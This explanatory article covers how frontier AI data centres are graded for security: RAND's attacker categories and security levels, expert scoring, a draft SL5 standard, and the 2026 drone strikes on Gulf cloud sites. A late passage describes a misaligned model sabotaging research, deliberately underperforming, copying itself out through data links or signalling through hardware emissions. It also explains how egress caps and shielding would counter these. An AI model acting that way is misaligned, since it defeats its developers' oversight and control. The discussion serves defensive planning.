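# Security rating of frontier AI training sites and deployments

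## What is rated, and what the ratings are for

A security rating for a frontier AI site is a grade that an assessor gives to a place where a developer trains or runs one of the most capable AI models of the day. Depending on the scheme, the grade indicates how much people would lose if the site failed, what kind of attacker is likely to target it, or how strong an attacker it could withstand. Owners and governments want such grades to help them choose what to protect and against whom, because they lack the money, skilled staff and time to protect every site against every attacker.

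Outsiders also need the ratings. In a study of how to protect AI models from theft, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, points out that general cybersecurity frameworks increasingly leave each organisation to set its own requirements. That works when a breach would hurt only the firm's own profits, but it works badly when the public would share the damage, because two firms can have very different ideas of adequate security and outsiders have no common scale for comparing them.

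### Training sites and deployments

Developers train a model by having computers pass enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, correcting the numbers a little each time until the network's output becomes useful. The finished numbers, called the model's *weights*, hold its abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A *training site* is the data centre, or linked group of data centres, where training happens. *Deployment* comes after training, when the developer loads the weights onto servers and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. The *deployment infrastructure* is the data centres, networks and interfaces that serve these users, who may be paying customers or the developer's own staff.

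The largest of these sites draw as much electricity as a city; San Diego averages about 800 megawatts. The research group Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2 in Tennessee at about 946. The order of the top two is uncertain, since only about four in five of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still calls Colossus 2 the world's largest by computing capacity. Any such list also goes out of date quickly, because the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

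Training and deployment often share a building. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre by its specialised hardware, common owner or operator and the closeness of its buildings, and developers may experiment, train and deploy in the same data centre. "Training site" therefore describes a site's current use, and the rating needs to be reviewed when that use changes.

RAND divides the ground more finely, into five environments in which a developer has to protect a model:

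- **Training**, where the weights come into being.
- **Research**, where staff experiment on large finished models, for example by fine-tuning them (training them a little further for some purpose).
- **Internal deployment**, where the developer's own organisation uses the model.
- **Public interface**, through which customers send requests over the internet and sometimes fine-tune the model.
- **Installation at another organisation**, which runs the model independently on its own premises.

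The same weights can be held at several training sites or deployments at once, and a thief needs to succeed at only one. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), internal models are high-value targets, but stealing one is probably no easier than stealing a publicly deployed model, and possibly harder.

### What an attacker wants

The weights are the main target for a thief because they are the product of the computing, data and improved methods that make a model expensive to develop. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs and needs only the hardware to run the model and its architecture, the plan of the network. Running the model was estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments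 of words), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the thief can then remove the model's safeguards, distribute an unrestricted version or, in the case of a rival state, eliminate what may be years of technological lead.

Attackers also want *algorithmic insights*, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to build or train models better. These are harder to guard than weights, because many employees need to know a model's architecture and any of them can carry it out in their head. Weights run to terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read them in full, so a developer can restrict copying and watch for it. Training data is even harder to keep secret, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from firms that also sell to others. RAND concentrates on weights because they matter most and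 are the part a developer can realistically defend.

Computing capacity and continuous service are assets of a different kind. An attacker can hijack a site's computing capacity to run other work, including a stolen model, or interrupt its service to hurt the people who depend on it.

As of December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights, although there had been reports of other breaches at AI companies (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). RAND had already counted one case, "and arguably two", in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. Both statements can be true because someone with authorized access can leak a file without breaking in. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft does not show that none has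 happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

### Theft, sabotage and interruption

*Theft* means someone takes a copy. The owner still has the original, may never notice, and cannot get the copy back. *Sabotage* means an attacker changes something so that a model or a site works wrongly. *Interruption* means work stops, for an hour or permanently. Training and deployment are exposed to all three, but not equally.

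Deployments are harder to protect from theft than training sites. Customers expect a model to be online at all hours, and RAND notes that this limits how far a commercial developer can isolate the servers that hold the weights. A training run serves no outside customers, so its owner can cut more connections. But training and research bring the weights, the data and the people with the algorithmic insights together in one organisation, where an insider can reach more than any customer can.

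Sabotage is a greater concern for training than for deployment. If an attacker tampers with the data or code during a training run, the fault can spread to every copy of the finished model, and the developer may not discover it until long after release. Tampering with one deployed copy is dangerous while it lasts, but the developer can replace that copy with a clean one.

Deployments and training runs are vulnerable to interruption in different ways. Users feel the loss of a deployment at once, but a developer can spread it over many sites so that the remaining ones take over if some are lost, provided they have spare capacity. A halted training run harms no customer that day and can usually resume from its last saved state. But a large run needs a great many chips working closely together, and if an attacker destroys the site, there may be no other site of the right size available. *Data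 centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) gives an estimate of one and a half to three years to build an ordinary above-ground data centre.

### The drone strikes of March 2026

War has since tested the idea that surviving sites will take over the work of those that are lost. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones began hitting Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Gulf. These were general cloud facilities, but the services that failed included Bedrock, which customers use to access AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build them.

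AWS groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into at least three *availability zones* of one or more data centres. The zones are physically separate but, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), all within 100 kilometres of each other, so data passes between them with little delay. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work.

At about 4:30 pm local time, objects struck a data centre in one of the three UAE zones and started a fire. AWS reported on its status dashboard that the fire department had cut the power, including the generators. The design worked at this point, as storage ran normally and customers who had spread their applications across zones were unaffected. But other customers were crowding into the two remaining zones, and AWS warned that new servers there would be slow to start and that some types might not be available on the first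 attempt.

About seventeen hours later, on the morning of 2 March, a second UAE zone lost power. Within minutes, AWS was also investigating a failure in Bahrain, where a drone had struck close to one of its facilities. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the strikes as simultaneous, but the AWS log shows the gap. AWS had still not restored the first UAE zone when the second lost power.

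AWS designs its main storage service, S3, to survive the total loss of one zone, but the UAE region had lost two of its three. Attempts to read and write S3 data failed at high rates. The database service DynamoDB also faltered, and many other AWS services depend on these two. Nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region, although existing servers in the third zone kept running. The web console and command-line tools, which customers needed to move out of the region, failed too.

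TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* counted nearly 60 services down, and the AWS list for the UAE alone eventually reached about 140. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. There was little disruption elsewhere, and Chan contrasts the local damage with earlier AWS software failures that spread around the world.

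AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the recovery time, from hours on 1 March to at least a day on 2 March and several months on 30 April. By then its Bahrain operations were entirely offline. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* had reported a further disruption there in March, and a second zone had failed in April. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering any data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone.

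An extra generator would not have prevented this. Nearby zones protect against faults that hit one place at a time, such as a fire or a power cut. But an attacker with drones can target two zones, and the short distance that lets zones share data quickly also puts them all within the attacker's reach. Most customers were saved by having a copy of their data in another region, or time to make one. Customers were responsible for arranging this themselves, and TechTarget notes that moving data is harder in countries whose laws require it to stay in the country.

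Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain facility was deliberately targeted to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. AWS would not comment, and Kahn could not establish whether US military computing was affected. If the claim is true, the attacker chose the site for the customers it was thought to serve, and ranking sites by megawatts would not have shown that risk.

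### Importance, attacker and protection

The danger to a site has three parts. *Threat* is who may attack and how likely they are to do it. *Vulnerability* is how likely an attack is to succeed. *Consequence* is how much people lose if it does. If each part has a number, multiplying the three gives the expected loss.

A rating can measure any one of them. An importance score measures consequence. A rating of the attacker measures threat. A grade for protection measures vulnerability from the other side, and normally makes sense only against a stated attacker, which is how RAND defines its five security levels. People call all three "security ratings", and an owner who takes one for another will spend money in the wrong place. Four invented sites show how:

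| Site | Chance of a serious attack in a year | Chance that it succeeds | Loss if it does (units) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Birch | 0.4 | 0.3 | 200 | 24.0 |
| Cedar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 4.5 |
| Dogwood | 0.1 | 0.8 | 20 | 1.6 |

Suppose the owner can afford to strengthen one site. Alder ranks first by importance, but it already has excellent protection. Cedar ranks first by threat, and Dogwood ranks first by weakness, though there is little to lose there. Birch ranks first on none of these measures, but its expected loss is more than twice that of the other three combined.

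Real estimates are less precise than these, because nobody knows to one decimal place how likely a state is to attack a given data centre in a year. Attackers also respond to defences, so strengthening Birch may lead to more attacks on Cedar. The multiplication is still useful as a check on any proposal to rank sites by a single column.

Ratings also mislead when they don't specify which harm they cover. Chan and Kahn both observe that the fences, guards and cameras at the Gulf data centres were there to stop people on the ground. An inspector could have given those defences the top rating on 28 February. Similarly, RAND's levels grade protection against the theft of weights. Its study excludes the integrity and availability of models, so a site could earn a high level and still be easy to disable from the air.

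Sometimes protection against one harm weakens protection against another. Jones reports that data centres in hardened bunkers cost more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building above ground, and that Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, advises keeping copies in different regions as the cheapest way to protect data. That is sound advice for a bank's records, but every distant copy of frontier weights is one more place to steal them from. RAND recommends that developers, from the second of its five security levels upward, gather all copies onto a limited number of closely watched systems.

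John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost told Jones that he expects governments to impose minimum security standards and audits as they come to see data centres as critical infrastructure. Passing such an audit will mean little unless the standard specifies what harm the site must prevent and what kind of attacker it must withstand.

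## Levels defined by the attacker a site can withstand

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a site can probably stop. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorted attacking operations into five categories, listed the methods someone could use to steal a model's weights, and estimated how likely each category was to succeed by each method. They then used these estimates and further advice from experts to list defences for each level.

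### Five categories of attacker

The *operational capacity categories*, OC1 to OC5, describe operations rather than organisations. A capable criminal gang counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable, and as OC3 when it spends months targeting one company.

| Category | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
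| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency or state-backed group | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion |

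Each category includes the abilities of those below it. Insiders don't fit the table well, since a disgruntled researcher doesn't have ten collaborators or a million dollars. Nevo and colleagues put them in OC3 because a robust defence against insiders costs about as much as one against a crime syndicate.

A state can do more than the dollar figures suggest. An intelligence agency has already paid for its tools and infrastructure, so another operation costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. An owner therefore needs SL5 protection only if one of those states would make the site one of its top targets.

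### From attack vectors to safeguards

An *attack vector* is one method of getting closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues list 38 in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. Without public evidence, they included it if several experts testified to real cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely.

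Each vector has five *feasibility scores*, one for each attacker category, which summarize the opinions of the experts consulted. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%.

A safeguard against a given vector first appears at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Suppose the experts score a vector 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4 for OC1 through OC5, as they did for one physical-access vector. OC4 is the first attacker to score above 1, so the safeguard starts at SL4, and an owner aiming for SL3 can leave it out. An owner aiming for SL5 also needs the safeguard, because the levels are cumulative, but faces an attacker with a 60–80% chance of success instead of 20–40%. The rule does not determine how much stronger the safeguard should then be.

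Applying the rule to all 38 vectors gives these numbers of new vectors at each level:

| Category of attack | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Misusing passwords and other credentials | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
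| AI-specific attacks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or planting people) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **All** | **10** | **5** | **14** | **8** | **1** | **38** |

The largest step is from SL2 to SL3, which brings 14 new vectors within the attacker's reach, including the first that work through insiders. The step from SL4 to SL5 adds just one, the military seizure of a site. SL5 is still far more demanding than SL4, because OC5 attackers are better at nearly everything OC4 attackers can do, and because Nevo and colleagues supplemented the rule with expert advice on how safeguards interact and how many layers of defence a site needs.

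Nevo and colleagues put the number of vectors that only states can use at "about a dozen" in their summary but at eight in their fifth chapter. The scores in the table give nine. Eight vectors score 1 up to OC3 and more than 1 at OC4, and a ninth, military seizure, first scores above 1 at OC5. The chapter's figure is therefore right for OC4 but one short for "OC4 or OC5", the chapter's own wording. A looser cut-off does not produce a dozen either, because counting a score of 2 as out of reach as well gives 17.

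### What each level adds

RAND defines each level by the attackers that a site can probably stop. It also gives each level a *benchmark*, which lists the minimum measures that experts thought would achieve this.

**SL1** is meant to withstand amateur attackers. The owner uses a cloud provider's data centres, keeps software reasonably up to date, requires more than a password at login, gives staff only the access their jobs require and records who uses that access. RAND considers this adequate only against the most trivial attackers.

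**SL2** should stop most opportunistic professionals. The owner applies the industry's normal good practice everywhere. The weights stay on servers, never on laptops. Guards control entry to the data centre, the security team logs every sensitive use of the weights and tracks copies, and outside reviewers test the defences. But the benchmark does not cover insiders, who are among the greatest risks at this level.

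**SL3** adds insiders and crime syndicates to the attackers a site must withstand. Fewer people may use the weights, and they must go through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need the approval of more than one person. The owner hires an elite outside team to attack the site, gives it the designs and code, and has it test what an insider could do. From this level on, a site also needs independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

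**SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading states. At the most critical points, the owner no longer trusts software or ordinary hardware, and uses special hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. *Confidential computing*, a set of processor features that shield data while it is being processed, protects the weights in use. The owner also vets investors, occasionally tests the integrity of employees and gives the security team the authority to refuse compromises on security.

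RAND is more cautious about **SL5** than SL4, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of its own. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except where the developer needs them to serve users, and nobody may approach the machines unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a serious fault.

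In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. It thought developing the missing measures might take about five years and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought that meeting the SL3 benchmark would already be enough to withstand every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed on how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. An SL2 rating therefore has much firmer expert support than an SL4 rating.

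### What the scores assume

The feasibility scores look like the probability that a site will lose its weights. They are something narrower.

The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 protection. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company also had that defence. The scores help an owner decide which attacks to prepare for, but they do not measure how well a safeguard works once installed. They could be used as the chances of success in the earlier example of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood only if all four sites were at SL1.

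An attack counts as a "success" if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief does not obtain them. A theft may require several successes, which would make it less likely than any one of them. But a thief who fails by one route can try another, and RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

Each category's score reflects its most capable member. This matters most in OC3, which contains criminals, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. All five human-intelligence vectors score 1 for OC2, but two of them score 4 for OC3. Because the OC3 column combines insiders and outsiders, an owner who trusts the staff and fears only outside hackers cannot use it to assess the danger from hackers alone.

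The experts also considered whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. The low scores for military seizure, 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, reflect reluctance to attempt it more than a shortage of soldiers. In a war, those scores could rise sharply even if attackers' capabilities stayed the same.

Finally, each score refers to one operation. If an operation succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* operations are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

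1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of ten operations has a 10% chance of success, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A 10% chance is in the middle of the range for a score of 1, which Nevo and colleagues describe as "likely infeasible". At 20%, the top of that range, the chance of at least one success in ten operations is 89%.

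Real operations are rarely independent. If all ten rely on the same flaw, and there is a 10% chance that the site has it, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 10%. If the attackers learn from each failure, the chance could exceed the 65% expected from independent attempts. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders. The owner of a site that attracts many attackers should still be wary of using a relevant score of 1 as a reason to leave out a safeguard.

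### Levels for algorithmic insights

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the levels from weights to algorithmic insights. These insights are valuable because they replace computing power. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

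Someone who steals a training method instead of model weights has no model to run, but can use the method in every model they build afterwards if they have the chips, data and engineers. The method may also be short enough to explain in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, and some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call.

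The revised framework keeps the five attacker categories and nine categories of attack but has 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new vectors, which include the risk from former employees, apply because people can see, overhear or talk about an idea. Experts rated several of the 44 as feasible even for OC1 attackers, mostly because these attacks exploit the defender's mistakes and need little skill.

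The new grades are called *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5. Each includes the weight-protection measures of the SL with the same number and adds others. A developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. Choosing ISL4 for insights and SL2 for weights would make no sense, because ISL4 already includes the SL4 measures.

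The main addition is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, staff informally tell only the teams that need to know. ISL3 has formal compartments with access lists and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job in one cannot read the files of another. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

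This hampers research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas. The other measures at the top levels restrict the researchers' own lives and work. ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships and reviews of what staff publish. ISL5 rules out remote work on the protected insights and includes living quarters on site. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be burdensome and that strong protection would need them, but disagreed about whether any given insight justified them. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the value of soundproofing and signal shielding, which most of those from the intelligence services considered essential.

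Extending the levels to insights makes a site harder to rate. An assessor can find out which machines hold the weights, but the people who know the insights go home, attend conferences and change jobs. An insight level therefore describes a whole organisation, and an assessor cannot establish it by inspecting one data centre.

### A draft standard for SL5

RAND outlined SL5 and left the engineering to others. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has taken on that work with staff from AI developers, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government. According to the Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and on the present path these developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six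 months of deciding to.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, in March 2026. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They wrote it as an *overlay*, a set of additions to an existing catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, and they state that a site will also need many other controls. An assessor therefore cannot yet use the draft to certify a site as SL5.

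The draft is meant to withstand RAND's OC5 attacker, but it protects more than RAND's levels do. It covers research, software, and the data entering and leaving the models, as well as the weights, and it is meant to prevent tampering and interruption as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues intend it mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a developer to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so cutting those models off from the internet would cost it less.

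The draft requires the network to have no connection to the outside world. The network may span several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Developers can train models and run them for their own staff on this network, but a model that customers use over the internet cannot meet the draft, however well its owner protects the servers.

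**Weight enclaves** are the innermost parts of the network and hold the machines that work directly with the weights. Only tested and digitally signed code may run there, and nobody may write and try out code there. Each enclave must be in a single facility. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave per second, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

The limit works because weights are much larger than most of a model's outputs. Suppose a training site called Elm holds a model with 2 terabytes of weights, and its owner caps outgoing data at 10 kilobytes per second. Copying the weights out would take 200 million seconds, or more than six years, even if nobody noticed. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, it would take 23 days. The lower cap still allows more than a thousand words of text per second, which may be enough for a small research team but would be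 far too little for a service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a cap, and they note that the method fails unless the outputs a site needs to send are much smaller than the model.

**Facilities** follow parts of ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed and shielded enclosure, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors. Wireless devices are forbidden, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is outside locked containers.

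These rules cover intruders and eavesdroppers but not drones or missiles, so the aim of preventing interruption is still largely unmet for the kind of attack that disabled the Gulf data centres.

Staff fall into five *sensitivity levels*, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what they can reach. SenL-1 is for staff with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and investigators interview candidates for the top two levels and their referees. Obligations also increase with the level. At SenL-3, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at SenL-4 they also give notice of travel. SenL-5 staff also accept restrictions that apply after they leave. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least one of them must take part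 in the joint approval of any operation on the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues identify three major open questions. The first is whether private companies, which lack a government's records and legal powers, can vet people well enough against a foreign intelligence service. The second is how to screen outside data, which may contain hidden instructions or examples designed to corrupt a model. The draft requires developers to hold and screen all such data before use, but no known method is reliable against a sophisticated attacker. The third is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state. If not, developers may be unable to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data on physical media.

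The draft also calls for AI chips that keep the weights secret even from the computer they are plugged into. But in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of this protection depends on that computer's processor, and the commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attack. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so developers must request them long before they buy.

The draft also lets a company's own security chief accredit its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much assurance this self-certification provides compared with a government's approval.

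### One scale for many attackers

A single scale from OC1 to OC5 is easy to remember and to write into a policy. RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification, because a group of attackers can be strong in some of money, skill, numbers, infrastructure and existing access but weak in others. It advises readers to choose the category that fits best and then adjust.

A single overall grade can hide large differences between sites. Consider two hypothetical sites, Fir and Hazel. Fir can stop OC4 attackers in eight of the nine categories of attack, but only OC2 attackers in human intelligence, because it has no programme against insider threats. Hazel can stop attackers only up to OC2 in all nine categories. Both sites are at SL2, since a thief needs only one way in. But Fir's owner could reach SL4 by fixing one weakness, while Hazel's owner has years of work ahead in every category. A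 separate grade for each category would show this difference and be much more useful than the overall level to an owner deciding what to buy next.

The scale also fits some attackers poorly. The scores concern only theft, so a state that is weak at hacking but has good missiles has no obvious place on it. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights in secret. Weights are much harder to protect than the levels imply if the company's own government is prepared to use force or legal powers against it.

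Another weakness is that the categories are based on headcounts and budgets from 2024. A small team directing capable AI agents may now be able to do what took a much larger team then. Nevo and colleagues also marked seven of the 38 vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as likely to change very rapidly. A rating based on the 2024 scores could therefore be out of date even if nothing at the site has changed.

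RAND warns that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are meant to inform a security team's decisions, and the team may have good reasons to depart from them. A company that says it has reached SL3 may mean that it has implemented every measure in the SL3 benchmark, or that it can stop a crime syndicate. The first claim is fairly easy to check, but implementing every measure does not guarantee that a site can stop a syndicate, and a site with an unusual design might be able to stop one without implementing them all. A contract or law that refers to a level needs to specify which meaning applies. RAND leaves it to others to judge which models need which level.

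The SL5 draft also has a gap where Thiergart and colleagues expect it to matter most. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for a *misaligned* model, one whose aims conflict with those of its developers. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the site, and they treat this as a kind of insider threat. They argue that the defences against states overlap substantially with those against such a model, which is true of escape. A cap on outgoing data slows a model as much as a spy, and shielded racks would block signals that a model tried to send through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

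Sabotage is harder to prevent in this way. At a developer that has automated its research, the protected models themselves design experiments and write the code. The draft confines these experiments to restricted environments outside the enclaves, which limits what the code can reach but does not show whether a model has deliberately done the research badly. RAND's attacker scale is also of little help. In OC3, an insider has extensive access but far fewer resources and less expertise than a criminal syndicate. A frontier model inside the network could have both the access and the expertise, and it has no headcount or budget that could be used to place it on the scale.

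## How expert panels produce the scores

To calculate how often an attack succeeds, an analyst needs the number of attempts and the number of successes. Nobody has published either number for thefts of frontier model weights, and much is still unknown about even famous attacks. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's study of weight security, gives an example in Rodriguez and Harris's interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Attackers, probably a group sponsored by Russian foreign intelligence, hid a backdoor in software updates from SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers spied on more than 200 of them, with about 14 months before anyone noticed. Investigators know which networks the attackers entered but not everything they took, because governments classify such details and companies play them down.

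An analyst who counted only known attacks would underestimate the best attackers. Surveying a company's employees would not help either, because most have no basis for an answer, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out about a similar question. That leaves the people who have carried out, investigated or defended against such attacks.

### How RAND scored the attacks

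RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government specialists in national security, six came from the information security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. The first interviews were informal, with open questions about attacks and safeguards, and interviewers skipped some questions depending on the person's expertise. They also asked whom else to consult, which helps find specialists but tends to draw a panel from one circle of acquaintances.

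The scoring then had four steps:

1. Experts estimated how feasible an attack vector was for each category of attacker, on the scale from 1 to 5.
2. RAND's researchers combined the answers into tentative scores and sent these back for comment, more than once.
3. Experts met at in-person workshops, discussed the scores with one another and commented again.
4. The researchers settled on one whole number for each pairing of vector and attacker.

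Because some experts had given ranges or comments instead of numbers, the researchers chose the final scores by judgement, looking for what they call a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. They set aside any score that known cases contradicted, such as one implying that a type of attacker could not do something it had already done several times.

That check tends to raise scores, because a documented success can rule out a low score, but a lack of documented successes cannot rule out a high one, since successes may be secret. Even so, RAND warns that its assessments may be too low, partly because the best attackers probably have methods that no expert on the panel has heard of.

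The table has 190 scores, one for each combination of 38 vectors and five categories of attacker. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. This saved time, but an expert who skipped a vector may have agreed with its scores or known nothing about it. A score that nobody challenged could rest on two or three first guesses, and readers can't tell this from the final number alone.

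### Where the experts agreed

The experts gave similar answers about digital attacks: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining access control and bypassing the main security system. They agreed more about attackers up to OC3 than about states. Most came to see insiders as a major risk that deserves a lot of effort.

The experts' answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and hard-to-get access to data or networks. Few academics study some of these methods, and only a few attackers use others. The experts were especially divided on *side-channel attacks*, which extract secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power use, and on access to a large stock of *zero-days*, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Most agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain.

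The experts also agreed least about SL4 and SL5, probably in part because most of the vectors that first appear at those levels are in the four categories where answers varied widely. By contrast, nine of the 15 vectors at SL1 and SL2 are ordinary digital attacks.

Agreement among panel members is weaker evidence than it looks. Experts on digital attacks have read much of the same research, so if that research is wrong, they will probably make the same mistake.

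### What averaging and rounding can hide

Because RAND's rule for placing safeguards depends on which attackers score above 1, a small change of opinion can decide whether an owner needs one. Suppose a panel scores one vector for OC4 attackers, and the organiser takes the average and rounds it:

| Experts' scores | Average | Rounded | Median | Experts above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 5 |
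| 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 4 |

With the first set of scores, the safeguard drops out of SL4, but it stays in if one expert changes a 1 to a 2. RAND did not average the scores mechanically, so its researchers could look more closely at a case like this. But a reader cannot see which scores were close or why the researchers decided as they did.

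In the third set, the expert who answered 5 may have misread the question, in which case using the ordinary average lets one mistake add a safeguard. Or they may be the only panel member who has seen classified evidence of a successful attack. If so, using the median (the middle answer) discards the best-informed opinion. An organiser can't tell from the numbers which explanation is right, and the expert may not be allowed to explain.

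The last two sets have the same average and median but call for different responses. Four experts who answer 3 all think the attack has a 40–60% chance of success. If the answers are 1, 1, 5 and 5, two experts put the chance at no more than 20% and two put it above 80%. They may be imagining different defences, or two of them may know something the others don't. The organiser should find out why they disagree before anyone buys equipment based on an average score of 3.

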